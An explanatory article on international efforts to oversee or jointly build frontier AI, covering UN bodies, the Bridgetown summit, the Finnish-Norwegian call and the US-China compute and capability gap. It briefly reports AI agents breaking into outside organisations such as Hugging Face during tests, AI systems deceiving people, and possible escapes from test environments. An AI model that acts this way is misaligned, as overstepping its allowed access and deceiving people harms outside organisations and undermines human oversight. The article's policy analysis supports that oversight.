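# International proposals to govern or jointly develop advanced AI, and why states build it separately

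## What would be coordinated, and who builds advanced AI now

Governments, United Nations bodies, researchers and AI companies have proposed that states cooperate on the most capable AI systems. Most proposals would have states oversee the companies that build these systems. Some would also limit how powerful the systems may become, and a few would have several countries build them in a shared laboratory. So far, countries have developed them separately. The United States and China, home to nearly all the leading developers, each have their own programme, in which domestic companies do the work under national control.

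### The terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A model at the frontier in January may be well behind it by December, so anyone who writes a rule for frontier AI has to define where the frontier begins. They can do this by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model, or by what the finished model can do. The US government has chosen to measure ability. According to heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*, a working group of the National Security Agency (NSA), the cybersecurity agency CISA and the Treasury is to develop a secret benchmark, which the NSA will use to decide which new models count as frontier models under a voluntary scheme for developers. A secret benchmark may be adequate for a domestic scheme, but it could hardly trigger a duty in an agreement between states,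 because the other parties would have to trust the NSA's result without being able to check it.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches skilled humans across most intellectual work. Definitions vary, so people who disagree about whether AGI has arrived may mean different things by it. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks.

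Since September 2026, the US government has also used the term "superintelligence", written as two words, in a much broader sense. *Donald Trump is trying to rename AI*, an opinion column in The Indian Express, recounts that President Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September that the United States would now call artificial intelligence "super intelligence", and that he hoped other countries would too. A week later he signed an order that requires federal agencies to use the new name in letters, reports and websites. The order's full text, in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, gives "Super Intelligence" the same scope that "artificial intelligence" already has in US law. Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* explains that this legal definition covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions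 towards objectives set by humans, so it would include a program that recommends films. The president's science adviser had until 28 November to propose a new definition for Congress. US officials who refer to "super intelligence" may therefore mean only AI, rather than the machines far beyond human ability that researchers call "superintelligence".

### Four degrees of coordination

States can coordinate on AI to four degrees, and proposals that sound alike often belong to different ones.

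The least demanding form of coordination is exchanging information. In *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Friederike Schüür of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, suggests that countries could detect AI incidents and tell one another about them, so that each wouldn't have to build its own monitoring system. This wouldn't require anyone to change what they build, but a government that wanted to keep an incident quiet probably could.

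Common standards and testing go further. In July 2026 a British and American study measured how well Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, could carry out cyberattacks. It scored 32.2 per cent overall, against an average of 76.2 per cent for the top US models (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). Countries that share a test can compare models without relying on developers' claims. They are obliged to act on the results only if they have also agreed on what should follow from them.

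The next degree of coordination is verified limits, which each party can check the others are keeping without relying on their word. For instance, states might agree that no one will train a model with more than a set amount of compute, and let inspectors into their data centres to check. The column in The Indian Express, by a defence and technology adviser, comes close to proposing this. It calls for mandatory independent testing of models above an agreed compute threshold and advance notice of large training runs, arguing that advanced chips are the main physical choke point. Enforcing these requirements would take much the same counting of chips as enforcing a cap, but the column says explicitly that none of them would halt research.

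The last degree of coordination is joint development. In a joint project, several governments would put money, chips and researchers into one laboratory and own the resulting models together, roughly as European states share the particle-physics laboratory CERN.

Joint development differs in kind from the other three forms of coordination. Under information exchange, common testing or verified limits, a company keeps its model, staff and earnings, and its home government keeps whatever advantage it gets from having the company on its soil. Joint development would require states to pool the technology itself, including the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A country in the lead has far more to lose by that than a country that is behind. Joint development would make checking easier among the members, who would see the work from the inside, but it would do nothing about a country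 that stayed out and built its own. Official proposals typically concern oversight. The statement that 20 countries and the European Union endorsed at the UN in September 2026, for example, covers testing, independent evaluators and safety standards for systems that companies build.

### Who builds frontier AI

Nighat Dad, whom Stokel-Walker describes as a former member of the UN's scientific panel on AI, told him that the power to slow AI development lies with "a handful of AI companies and the few governments that host them". Most of these companies are American. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, combines the results of many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Every model at the frontier of that index since 2023 has come from the United States. The main developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI, all of them private companies.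 Google's AI division, Google DeepMind, is partly British, and Epoch lists it under both countries.

Some of these companies use machines they do not own. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), OpenAI gets most of its compute from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic gets most of its compute from Google and Amazon. Inspectors checking a limit on training would therefore have to deal with the cloud companies as well as the developers. They would also have to account for capacity outside the top frontier developers, which Epoch AI finds do not use most of the world's AI compute.

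China's developers are companies too, though the state supports them. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* divides them into technology giants, such as Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, and a handful of start-ups, such as DeepSeek and Zhipu (also called Z.ai). Moonshot is another start-up. The distinction between company and public institution is not always clear. Epoch, for example, credits Zhipu's GLM models jointly to the firm and to Tsinghua University, a state university in Beijing. The Chinese firms are much smaller than their American rivals. Most of them publish the weights of their best models, so anyone can download and run them. Airbnb, DoorDash and Coinbase are among the US companies that have adopted Chinese models, according to El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026). Publishing weights matters for any agreement on limits because no government can recall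 a model once people around the world have copies.

Elsewhere, only a few firms build advanced AI, and they are some way behind the leading developers. The best known is Mistral, in France. Its Mistral Medium 3, released in May 2025, scored about 135 on Epoch's index, roughly level with a model Anthropic had released the previous October. OpenAI's o3, released a month before Mistral's model, scored about 147. Another of these firms is Cohere, in Canada. None of the developers named here is a joint project of several states.

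### How far apart the two countries are

The United States has far more AI compute than China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records, as of 27 October 2026, that 72 per cent of the AI compute added since 2022 is in the United States and about 10 per cent is in China, including chips that China makes itself. The gap is wider when measured by ownership. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned over 70 per cent of the world's AI compute, while all Chinese companies together owned just over 5 per cent. The American advantage is therefore about seven to one by location and at least fourteen to one by ownership. 80,000 Hours puts it at roughly sixteen to one.

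The ownership figures leave out two significant sources of Chinese compute, chips smuggled into China and capacity that Chinese firms rent abroad. Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100s, a standard high-end AI chip, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate would be about a third of all China's compute. Even the top of the range is only about a third of what Google alone owned, so smuggling cannot come near closing the gap.

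The models themselves are much closer, though how close depends on the measure. One measure is how many months ago the best American models were as good as the best Chinese models are now. Epoch AI finds an average lag of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14, in data that run to December 2025. More recent estimates are similar. 80,000 Hours gives six and a half months, and Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*, from late November 2026, cites an Epoch estimate of six to seven months between Zhipu's GLM 5.3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and suggests that the lag could grow to nine.

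The US lead over China sometimes almost disappears when models' scores are compared directly. Business Today (2026) reported that Stanford University's 2026 AI Index declared the gap "effectively closed", with Anthropic's top model 2.7 per cent ahead in March. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) summarises a Bloomberg Intelligence report of 5 October that put the gap at 3 per cent on LiveBench, a general test of reasoning and other tasks, down from 15 per cent earlier in the year. DeepSeek's best model scored 81.1 and Anthropic's scored 83.4.

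These findings conflict less than they seem to. When strong models all score near the top of a test, half a year of progress may add only two or three points. Harder or more specialised tests show larger gaps, as the cyberattack study did in July. In late November, Tom's Hardware found Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 65 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many benchmarks, and the leading Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, at 47. Some of that gap may come from a recent change to the index, which now includes tests on which Chinese models do worse. At the end of 2026, China's best models seem to be six to nine months behind overall, nearly level on some popular tests, and far behind in cyberattack, the ability that worries governments most now.

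The lag may well grow, because a US rule that took effect on 19 November restricts Chinese companies' access to advanced American chips in overseas data centres. People familiar with Moonshot told reporters that the company expects its usual six months between major releases to stretch to a year or longer if it loses that access entirely (The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*).

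### Why the question became urgent in 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own with software tools, broke into outside organisations during tests. The main case was the July break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The Indian Express reports that in the same month over 1,300 employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind signed an open letter urging Washington to regulate AI and slow its advance. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on developers to "pace the frontier", meaning to slow down until safety work and independent oversight catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the idea, though Stokel-Walker notes that they offered little detail. El Financiero reports that this change of mind followed a series of incidents in which AI had behaved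 in unpredictable and disturbing ways. Some observers suspect the large companies of wanting rules that smaller rivals cannot afford. The companies cannot bring about an international slowdown by themselves, and El Financiero judged in October that neither the Trump administration nor Beijing seemed willing to pursue one.

### Two ways to describe the race

Arguments over whether the two governments could hold back together often draw on two models from game theory. One is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would gain from mutual restraint. A promise to slow down is then unreliable, because each side gains by breaking it. David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, reasoned along these lines when he said that the United States was only six to nine months ahead and that "every month counts", as quoted by 80,000 Hours.

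In an assurance game, each side prefers restraint if it is confident that the other will also hold back. The obstacle is doubt about the other side, which reliable verification might be enough to remove.

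## The United Nations: from an advisory body to a proposed risk framework

Both sides must trust whoever carries out verification. The United Nations is an obvious candidate, since almost every state belongs to it, but its members have never given it that job for AI. Since 2023 the UN has set up an advisory body, a scientific panel and a forum for debate. In November 2026 its Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked states to write a shared framework for managing AI risks. These proposals cover oversight of AI that companies build and help for poorer countries that want to use it.

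### The Advisory Body and the Global Digital Compact

Guterres suggested an advisory body in 2020 and set up the UN's AI Advisory Body in October 2023. According to TRT World, the UN chose its 39 members, who came from 33 countries, from more than 2,000 candidates. They worked in government, business or civil society but served in a personal capacity, so nothing they wrote could commit a state or an employer. The body's final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (September 2024), claims only "a majority consensus" and states that no member was expected to endorse every point.

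The members recommended an international scientific panel to assess what AI can do and how dangerous it is, and a global dialogue on how to govern it. They also wanted a "standards exchange" to make technical standards compatible across countries, and a global fund to narrow the gap between rich and poor. Guterres's statement on the report also lists a data framework to help local AI industries and a small AI office inside the UN to support the other proposals. These proposals all involve information exchange, common standards or aid, and none would limit what a company may train.

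The Advisory Body did not recommend a new UN agency for AI, but its members thought the world might need one later and encouraged further study. They probably held back because an agency that inspects or licenses needs rules to apply, and in 2024 there were no worldwide rules on advanced AI. TRT World reports that 118 countries of the global South were entirely missing from the discussion. A panel to establish the facts and a forum to discuss them would have to come before such an agency.

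Days after the report appeared, at the Summit of the Future in New York, all 193 member states adopted the Global Digital Compact, which commits them to cooperate more closely on AI. A year later Guterres, in *Secretary-General's remarks at High-level Multi-Stakeholder Informal Meeting to Launch the Global Dialogue*, called the Compact "the first universal agreement on AI governance". That is generous, because UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, had issued a recommendation on AI ethics in 2021, which Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026) describe in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* as the first widely adopted global standard on the subject. The Compact mattered mainly because, in Guterres's view, it gave the UN a mandate to create the bodies that the advisers had recommended.

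### The Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue

The General Assembly created two of those bodies in one resolution, which Digital Policy Alert's *UN General Assembly adopted resolution on establishment of Independent International Scientific Panel* dates to 26 August 2025.

The 40 experts on the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI analyse existing research and publish a yearly assessment of the technology's opportunities, risks and effects. Their task doesn't entitle them to test a company's unreleased model or demand its internal data, so they depend largely on what developers and outside evaluators choose to publish about frontier AI. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a meeting and can't make rules. Its mandate, according to the programme in the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*, is to let governments and others discuss cooperation, share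 good practice and hold open discussions.

States adopted the resolution by consensus. *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, the United Nations' official summary of that morning's session, also records what the main groups wanted from the resolution. Iraq, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries, warned others not to mistake the bloc's "considerable flexibility" in the negotiations for a retreat on its priorities, above all help with building AI capacity. Denmark, speaking for the European Union, stressed the Panel's scientific independence. The United States did not force a vote on the AI resolution, although that same morning it forced one on an unrelated text about cooperation with a group of former Soviet states and cast the only vote against that text.

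Six months later, in February 2026, the United States asked for a recorded vote on appointing the 40 people Guterres had recommended for the Panel. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* gives the result as 117 in favour, two against (the United States and Paraguay) and two abstentions (Tunisia and Ukraine). The other 72 of the UN's 193 members did not register a vote.

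The American delegate objected more to the Panel itself than to its members. She called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and urged the UN to keep to peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid. Ukraine's delegate supported the Panel but had "serious reservations" about Russia's nominee, who he said helped to manage a leading Russian state bank.

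Unlike the United States, its allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China, according to The Pioneer's *UN panel on impact of artificial intelligence*. But a state could vote for 40 experts without burdening its own companies, so the large majority is weak evidence of how the same states would vote on binding rules. Supporters also wanted different things from the Panel. China's delegate asked it to treat capacity-building as a "core issue". Britain's delegate, concerned about the Panel's credibility, urged its members to agree on and publish procedures for weighing evidence and handling disagreement.

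### Geneva, July 2026

The Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Stokel-Walker puts attendance at more than 3,000 people, with delegations from 163 countries and over 1,000 other organisations. Guterres later said that 111 of the participating countries had never before taken part in any discussion on AI. He can't have meant this literally, because every UN member had adopted the Global Digital Compact two years earlier. He was probably thinking of meetings of smaller groups, such as the G7 or the OECD, that most of these countries don't belong to.

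The Panel presented its preliminary report at the meeting. Its co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and pioneer of modern AI, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. In interviews for Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026), Bengio said that AI was approaching or overtaking human ability in many fields, and advancing faster than scientists could understand it or governments could adapt. He pointed to growing evidence that AI systems deceive people. He also said that as the systems grow more capable, scientists can't guarantee that they won't cause catastrophic harm, either on their own or when malicious people use them.

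That claim is about missing assurance, not the probability of a catastrophe, and governments can accept it while disagreeing entirely about what to do. Hickok and colleagues, who work at a research group that campaigns for AI rules based on human rights, draw attention to other parts of the preliminary report, which give evidence of human rights violations, growing harm to women and children, and damage to democratic institutions.

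At the meeting, Guterres put safety first among four priorities. In his opening speech, which the United Nations published, he argued that when countries agree on how to test systems and assign responsibility, "safety travels with the technology". He also announced a pledge on child safety, an initiative on AI's environmental effects, a Global Fund for AI and a network of centres to help countries build AI capacity. Global Issues' *Guterres* (2026) reported later in July that more than 20 countries, including China, had nominated centres for the network. By November, the network had 27 centres in five regions.

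AI companies gained a separate route into the UN's work on AI when the International Telecommunication Union, the UN's agency for communications technology, launched a commission on AI around the same time. Its more than 40 founding members include people from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. Stokel-Walker reports that the commission's first meeting called for action on trust, access and practical uses of AI, none of which amounts to oversight of frontier models.

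### The Security Council, September 2026

The Security Council can bind every member state on matters of peace and security, but any of its five permanent members, which include the United States, China and Russia, can veto a decision.

The Security Council first met on the risks of AI in 2023. At that meeting, China said the technology must not become a "runaway horse", and the United States warned against using it to censor or repress people. The Council held further meetings in 2024 and 2025. According to the United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*, speakers at the 2025 debate called AI a "double-edged sword" and warned that its misuse as a weapon could threaten humanity's existence.

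On 23 September 2026 the heads of the AI companies briefed the Council. According to Arab News' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*, Sam Altman of OpenAI told the Council that laboratories in San Francisco could not make the most important decisions alone. He said governments accountable to their people had to shape those decisions, which would require international cooperation.

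Dario Amodei of Anthropic was more specific, calling for "narrow" agreements that every state could support, beginning with a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. He also wanted common standards for testing whether models might escape control or be misused, better evaluation and verification methods, and international reporting of serious incidents. His list did not include a cap on how capable models may become. He said Anthropic would slow down "as much as necessary" to make each release safe, according to dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026), but this commitment covered only his own company.

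Clément Delangue, a co-founder of Hugging Face, spoke about the attack on his company that summer. He too wanted better monitoring and disclosure of incidents, but he disagreed about the main danger, which he saw as the "asymmetry" of powerful AI between attackers and defenders, and between a few companies or countries and everyone else. He therefore defended open-source models and objected to "fear-based narratives". Such models are hard to govern through any test-and-approve scheme, because no one can recall them after a failed test.

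The governments were further apart. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, opposed a global regulatory body and said that countries should build their own expertise and institutions and cooperate internationally to share best practice. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for stronger regulation, emergency response mechanisms and cross-border cooperation. The French foreign minister called for an international framework, and the British foreign secretary promised to put AI at the centre of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026) reports these four positions but no Russian statement. Russia's vote for the Panel and its nominee on it at least suggest that Moscow accepts a UN role in assessing the technology.

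Kratsios accepted information exchange but rejected any larger role for a world body. Fu's statement was compatible with common standards or even verified limits, but he named no limit that China itself would accept. Because the United States and China each have a veto, the Security Council could adopt only what both governments wanted. A ban on AI-assisted biological weapons is a plausible candidate, because neither government openly seeks such weapons.

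### The Bridgetown summit

Two months later the UN and Barbados held a one-day Special Summit on AI Safety in Bridgetown, the Barbadian capital. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technology, presented the summit as a way to use the attention AI had drawn in New York in September, when 135 leaders had raised concerns about AI, compared with three in 2017. He also pointed to the recent Finnish-Norwegian and French calls for control of advanced models.

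Guterres made his main proposal at the close, on 23 November. He asked member states to develop a multilateral framework for AI risk management "within the next year", "backed by independent and credible oversight", as quoted in Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*. The UN's own news service, republished by allAfrica (2026), reports that he called on states to "begin discussions" on such a framework. That is a weaker request, because a state could meet it just by attending a meeting.

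The framework would have these parts:

- safety measures that countries share, with clear safeguards and standards
- common methods for testing models
- a basic level of transparency
- independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models
- help for countries that could not otherwise put the rest into practice

Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that Guterres also wanted countries to tell one another about serious incidents and near misses, so that each could learn from the others' failures. In his opening speech, he spoke of comparable assessments and common terminology, according to WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026). These would let one country use another's test results, but he was not asking for identical national rules.

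Gill had tried to lower expectations beforehand. "It's not a treaty, it's not regulation", he said in Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026), adding that countries could use the framework to build up their own safety institutions. This leaves it unclear how the promised oversight would work. If each country applies the framework at home, a body appointed by Washington would oversee American models, and a developer in California would have no duty to admit an evaluator chosen by the UN. Guterres's framework belongs with proposals for common standards and testing. It contains no cap that an inspector could check, and it would not have states build frontier AI jointly.

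The summit did have something to offer countries without such developers. According to World Bank figures cited by Gill, high-income countries have 500 computer security incident response teams and low-income countries have six. An AI-assisted attack can reach a bank in either group. A shared testing method and a warning from abroad would be much more useful to a government with no team of its own than to the United States.

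#### Who came

Attendance was broad, but the two leading countries did not send very senior representatives. The UN expected about 150 participants, in person and online, though Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“* cites a UN figure of over 250. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, co-hosted the summit. The UN announced that ministers from Norway and Finland would attend, along with heads of national AI safety institutes, industry leaders and members of the Scientific Panel, which held its second meeting alongside the summit. The United Arab Emirates sent a minister of state, Noura Al Kaabi, who spoke about languages and cultural heritage, according to WAM's *Noura Al Kaabi participates in Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety* (2026). President Macron of France and Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, sent video messages.

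The United States was to send a senior diplomat and the UN expected "Chinese experts", so neither country was due to send a minister. Berliner Zeitung later found no evidence that either country had committed to the framework. It also cited an article by Gill and Renata Dwan, who recall that neither country backed earlier central initiatives on AI safety.

The organisers kept military uses of AI off the agenda. This probably made it easier to gather so many governments, but it also excluded the uses that rival states have most reason to fear from each other. Guterres still told the summit that the capacity to turn AI into a weapon lay with two countries and a few companies, and he repeated his demand for a ban on autonomous weapons, which select and kill people without a human decision. States have been discussing those weapons separately in Geneva, and shortly before the summit they extended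 the talks to 2028.

#### What came out of it

The organisers planned no negotiated outcome, and there was none. The hosts issued a Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, which urges governments, companies, banks and foundations to invest more in the AI capacity of the global South. This political appeal contains no firm pledges of money. Guterres wants his proposed fund for AI capacity to start with about $3 billion, but Berliner Zeitung notes that the declaration names no donors.

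Participants also proposed that countries in a region share pools of graphics processors, the chips that run most AI, so that each has a basic level of computing power. This came closer to joint development than anything else at the summit, but it is far less ambitious than a shared frontier laboratory. It would let a country run existing models and test or adapt them for its own languages. The Panel had just published a brief recommending such tests, because current models perform worse, and can be less safe, in many African languages and Caribbean creoles.

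Mottley asked for stronger measures. She agreed that a laboratory should pay if one of its AI agents hacked a Barbadian bank, and that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to a company's models in an emergency. She wanted this to be "a condition of the sale". Macron similarly argued that companies should have to accept the principles of his Paris call before entering a market. Neither idea requires the consent of the United States or China, since a country can decide for itself what its banks and ministries buy.

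Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, after ten years. His successor will have about eleven months to meet the deadline Guterres set.

### The report on artificial general intelligence

A separate group of experts has asked the UN for much more. In 2025 the Council of Presidents of the UN General Assembly convened a panel on artificial general intelligence, whose report is titled *Governance of the Transition to Artificial General Intelligence*. The report has quite different standing from the work of the Scientific Panel, though people sometimes confuse the two.

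The Council of Presidents is a nonprofit association of former presidents of the General Assembly. It is not a UN organ, and the General Assembly did not commission the report. The experts can recommend that the Assembly act, but the Assembly has no obligation to reply. By contrast, member states voted to create the Scientific Panel.

The experts start from the view that AGI differs from present AI and poses its own dangers. *The UN's New AI Panel* (2026), a Fair Observer opinion column that supports them, defines AGI as a system that can solve unfamiliar problems, rewrite its own code and pursue goals beyond human control. This goes well beyond the usual definition, which requires only that AI match skilled humans. Much of the column's urgency comes from treating the ability to do skilled work and the ability to escape human control as the same thing, but an AI could do a lawyer's or an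 engineer's job without being able to escape its owner.

The experts want a global observatory to track progress towards AGI, international certification that AGI systems are safe, and a UN convention and a UN agency on AGI. They first want the General Assembly to hold a special session. Certification would be a form of common testing, and a convention could create legal duties based on the results, which the Bridgetown framework would not do. All of these measures are still forms of oversight, and the agency would supervise AGI that others built.

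Supporters of the proposed agency argue that the UN's usual process, in which a panel reports and a forum then discusses, could take longer than the technology takes to develop. An objection is that states would have to set up the agency before they agree on what AGI is or which systems would need a certificate. The Advisory Body considered an agency in 2024 and chose not to recommend one. The United States, where most of the systems in question would come from, has since voted against a panel that only writes reports.

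No government appears to have taken up the proposal. Under the UN Charter, the Security Council or a majority of member states can request a special session, so former presidents of the Assembly can't call one. In April 2026 the Fair Observer column was still urging Guterres to push for the session and circulate the report, but named no state that supported either step.

### Is the UN the right forum?

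The simplest complaint about the UN's work is that no one has to follow it. The Panel assesses, the Dialogue discusses, and the proposed framework would be voluntary. Tony Oweke, a former digital adviser to Kenya's UN mission who helped to secure the creation of the Panel and the Dialogue, told Stokel-Walker that the companies' new interest in slowing down was unlikely to change anything material at the UN in the short term. States can next review the two bodies in 2027 or 2028, and might then give them "more teeth". He also said that technology companies had called on governments to act together but had "failed to show up in any meaningful ways" when the UN discussed AI.

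The UN is also slow. According to an article from the Stimson Center, a research institute in Washington, many UN procedures date from "an era of telegrams". The Advisory Body recommended a scientific panel in September 2024, states created it eleven months later, its members took office in February 2026, and their preliminary report appeared that July. Almost no one opposed the recommendation, yet the first report took 22 months, more than twice as long as the best Chinese models lag behind the best American ones.

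Oweke answers that states don't need to wait for the scheduled review. Any of them can bring a resolution to the General Assembly at any time, and the United States itself introduced the first one on AI, with China following. However, General Assembly resolutions on such matters are recommendations, so this faster route would not produce a binding text.

Critics fault the UN's mandate for opposite reasons. The American delegate thought that it reached too far. The Fair Observer column argues that it is too broad and vague to deal with AGI, and the Geneva meeting gives that complaint some support. According to the United Nations, Guterres spoke there about protecting children and about "killer robots", and the president of the General Assembly spoke about sexual deepfakes. These are serious problems, but addressing them all leaves less time to consider who should check a frontier model before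 its release. However, a forum with wide membership needs a broad agenda. Estonia's ambassador Rein Tammsaar, who co-chaired the meeting, pointed out that many of the 163 delegations in Geneva worry most that they will never catch up. They would have little reason to attend a forum that discussed only superintelligence.

The UN's defenders base their case on its legitimacy. Guterres argues that only the UN represents the whole world, and said in New Delhi in February 2026 that the future of AI "cannot be decided by a handful of countries" (UN India (2026)). In Bridgetown he also conceded that the institutions founded after the Second World War, including the UN, are "not adequately equipped" for a shift of power from states to companies, and called for deep reform. Nighat Dad, the former Panel member, told Stokel-Walker that the UN can still keep other countries from being merely "the track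 that the AI race is run on".

Friederike Schüür, the Ada Lovelace Institute researcher who suggested shared monitoring of incidents, proposes a more limited role for the UN. It would handle problems that cross borders, and national governments would handle whatever they can do alone. This seems the most defensible role for the UN at present, because sharing warnings benefits more countries as more of them join, and even Kratsios's position allows it.

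However legitimate, an agreement that 191 countries signed without the United States and China would cover almost none of the leading developers. Oweke says that any UN role beyond hosting blunt discussions depends on convincing the US government and its allies, which he calls "an extremely uphill task". But if the other 191 countries adopted a common test and refused to buy models that failed it, developers would have a commercial reason to comply, whatever their own governments thought of the UN. Barbados could achieve little by doing this alone, but a large group of countries might achieve a good deal if its members were willing to go without the best models until developers complied.

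## Calls by groups of states: Finland and Norway, then Paris

Outside the UN, groups of governments have also tried to agree on terms for AI developers. Britain held the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The United States, China and the United Kingdom signed its non-binding declaration, which acknowledged that the most capable models could do serious harm.

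Further summits took place in Seoul in 2024, Paris in February 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026. In Seoul, companies promised to publish safety frameworks in time for the Paris summit, but the French organisers left any follow-up out of the programme, according to *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, published by the British defence research institute RUSI. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* says that delegates heard from the opening address onwards that they could dismiss existential risk as science fiction, while other groups hastily arranged talks in nearby hotels on company safety frameworks.

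China signed the Paris summit's statement, along with about 60 other countries and organisations, but the United States and the United Kingdom did not. Their objections seem to have been nearly opposite. HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* quotes a British spokesperson as saying that the statement lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and avoided harder questions about national security. Aktuálně.cz's *USA a Británie na summitu v Paříži nepodepsaly deklaraci o umělé inteligenci* reports that the United States gave no immediate reason for declining, but that Vice President JD Vance warned the summit against regulation that would hold AI back. China gave up little by signing, because the statement concerned only civilian AI and promoted aims such as openness and inclusion.

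### The Finnish-Norwegian call

On 21 September 2026, President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched a much more specific text, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), at UN headquarters in New York. It proposes oversight of models that companies build, with separate demands for companies, governments and UN members.

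The signatories want companies to develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before a model's release and independent evaluation by qualified people with "sufficient access". They don't name an authority that would make the testing mandatory. A law in Norway or Kenya would apply to American developers only when they did business there. "Sufficient access" could mean only sending the model questions, as a customer would, or it could mean examining its weights and the versions that staff use internally, and developers have commercial reasons to grant less access.

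Testing before release would also do little to prevent incidents like those that prompted the call. The break-in at Hugging Face happened during a test, as did attacks on other organisations by models from Anthropic and Meta, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. Preventing a repeat would require rules on how companies contain models during training and testing, which the call leaves to the companies' own protocols.

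The signatories ask governments and regional organisations for common standards and shared reporting of serious safety incidents. They also want countries in every region to have access to scientific expertise and evaluators they can trust. These requests for information exchange and common testing are probably the easiest part of the call to accept. Governments would still have to decide which incidents count as serious. Few people would dispute that a break-in at another company is serious, but a developer might treat a failed escape from a test environment as a routine finding. Governments would also have to agree on who receives a report, how soon, and whether a developer's home government may withhold it for security reasons.

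#### What the proposed institution would have to do

The most ambitious demand is that UN members "explore creating" a new international institution. It would set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses capability thresholds.

To set standards, it would need staff who understand current models and a quick way to replace tests that newer models have made obsolete. States would have to decide whether its standards would be binding or only advisory.

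"Enable verification" could mean that the institution sends its own inspectors into laboratories and data centres, which would require the consent of the host governments. It could also mean that the institution only approves methods and accredits evaluators, leaving each country to check its own companies. A government could sign the call with either meaning in mind.

A capability threshold is a measured level of ability that triggers an agreed duty or meeting. Suppose that states chose an AI system's ability to attack a hospital's computer network without human help. They would have to agree on a test, the score that counts as crossing the threshold, and who runs the test. The developer would usually learn the result first, perhaps well before release, so it would need a duty to report it and a home government willing to enforce that duty. States would then have to meet quickly, with some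 idea of what the meeting could decide. If the meeting couldn't delay a release or demand better security, it would only be a discussion, but it would still give other governments a warning they can't count on now.

The call creates no agency, specifies no thresholds and sets up no mandatory testing regime, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out. This vagueness probably helped attract signatures, since a government that favours inspectors and one that wants only an annual meeting can both agree to explore an institution. Guterres welcomed the call the day it launched and repeated the request for an institution, according to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026).

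The signatories did not ask for a pause or a slowdown. Støre came closer in the official announcement, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), saying that work on the most advanced models must proceed at a speed that lets people keep control of it.

#### Where it would sit

The two organisers also differed over the forum. Stubb told Politico that he would prefer a new UN body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civil nuclear sites to check that states don't divert material to weapons. But he wanted to leave the question open so that no one would reject the idea merely because the UN was involved. Støre hoped that the G7, and the G20 under Britain's presidency in 2027, would take up the idea, because he considered both groups more focused than the UN. The Greek news site enikos.gr relayed both men's remarks.

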